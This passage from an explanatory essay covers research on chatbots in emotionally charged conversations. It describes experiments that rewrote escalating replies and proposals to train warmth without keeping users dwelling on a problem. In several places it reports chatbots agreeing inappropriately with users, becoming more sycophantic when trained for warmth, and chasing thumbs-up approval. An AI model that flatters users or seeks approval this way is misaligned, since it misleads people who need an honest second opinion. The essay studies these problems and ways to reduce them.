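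The researchers then found the first reply in a conversation that scored at least 7. They continued the conversation from that point twice, once with the original reply and once with a calmer version that another model had written. The same chatbot wrote all the later replies. Across 482 conversations, the next reply was less concerning after the calmer version. The difference was modest (a coefficient of −0.41 on the ten-point rating), but it did not fade significantly over five further turns.

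This is an experiment, so it shows more than the chat logs could about how a chatbot's earlier replies affect its later ones. If a chatbot has already called Hannah hostile, removing that one statement may make its next few replies fairer. But the judge read the preceding conversation, including the rewritten reply, so it may have rated later replies more favorably because the whole exchange looked calmer.

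The user's message had a larger immediate effect than the chatbot's reply. In a second experiment, the researchers rewrote the user's message just before the concerning reply. Dividing each test statistic by the square root of 482 gives an effect of about 1.7 standard deviations for the user's message and 0.4 for the chatbot's reply. The comparison is rough because the first figure measures the effect on the very next reply, while the second measures the effect on a reply one turn later. Still, it suggests that an upset user's next message can easily undo a chatbot's good reply.

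Weilnhammer and colleagues suggest that developers could use a classifier to spot early escalation and rewrite the reply before the user sees it. Even frequent false alarms would do little harm, since a user who is fine would just get a slightly calmer reply. The University of Oxford cautions that the conversations were stress tests and do not show how often such problems occur in ordinary use. Nobody has yet tested whether real users calm down after such a rewrite.

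### Keeping the warmth without the dwelling

The studies of friends suggest training chatbots to keep comforting the user, but also to help them understand the problem or decide what to do once the conversation stops producing anything new. When Mia says she feels sick and has reread Hannah's "Fine" yet again, the chatbot could say that waiting is horrible, that only Hannah knows what she meant, and that they could work out what Mia might say to her tomorrow.

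The evidence for this target is incomplete, because co-reflection only weakly predicted later symptoms and the Dutch school trial has no results yet. The target is sensible mainly because little would be lost if the theory is wrong. Mia would still get sympathy and some help with her problem.

Developers could train for this with pairs of replies that are equally warm and differ only in whether they keep the user dwelling on the problem, so that training doesn't discourage warmth. They should also include quarrels in which the user is right, so the model doesn't learn to disagree by reflex. The agents in the study by Chen and colleagues used a similar idea against deception. Their best method paired true and false statements in otherwise identical prompts, so the model had to respond to whether a statement was true and couldn't simply learn to contradict the prompt.

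Users may prefer the agreeable version anyway, as they did in one of the experiments by Ibrahim's team. Much of the appeal seems to come from feeling understood, which a warm reply can provide without taking sides. Some of it probably comes from being told they are right, so a company that trains for this target should expect slightly lower ratings. The users who most need a second opinion may also be the most likely to dislike getting one. Across the 14 models that Bhattacharjee's team tested, the rate of inappropriate agreement was 34 percent with users who signalled that they didn't want disagreement and 14 percent with those who welcomed it.

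Warmth and honesty may also be harder to combine in training than in theory. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher in which training models to be warm could reduce their accuracy and increase sycophancy. Weilnhammer's team adds that more empathy might reduce overt harm but promote emotional dependence. Pulipaka's team reduced sycophancy in GPT-6 Astra without making it cold by instructing it to be both accurate and warm, but they did not train the model to do this. Developers who try to train a model to be both will need to measure coldness and dependence as well as agreement.

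A more basic objection is that companies should not steer people's feelings at all. Mia may want to be angry for an evening, and a chatbot that keeps suggesting a conversation with a violent partner could put someone in danger. The objection is a strong argument against rewarding a model whenever users report less distress, because flattery or distraction might achieve that more easily than help would. It is a weaker argument against rewarding better replies, since a chatbot trained on thumbs-up clicks already pushes people's feelings in whatever direction earns approval. Developers can limit the intrusion by having the chatbot ask whether Mia wants to talk or to work out what to do. If she only wants to talk, it can listen without suggesting new disasters for her to worry about.
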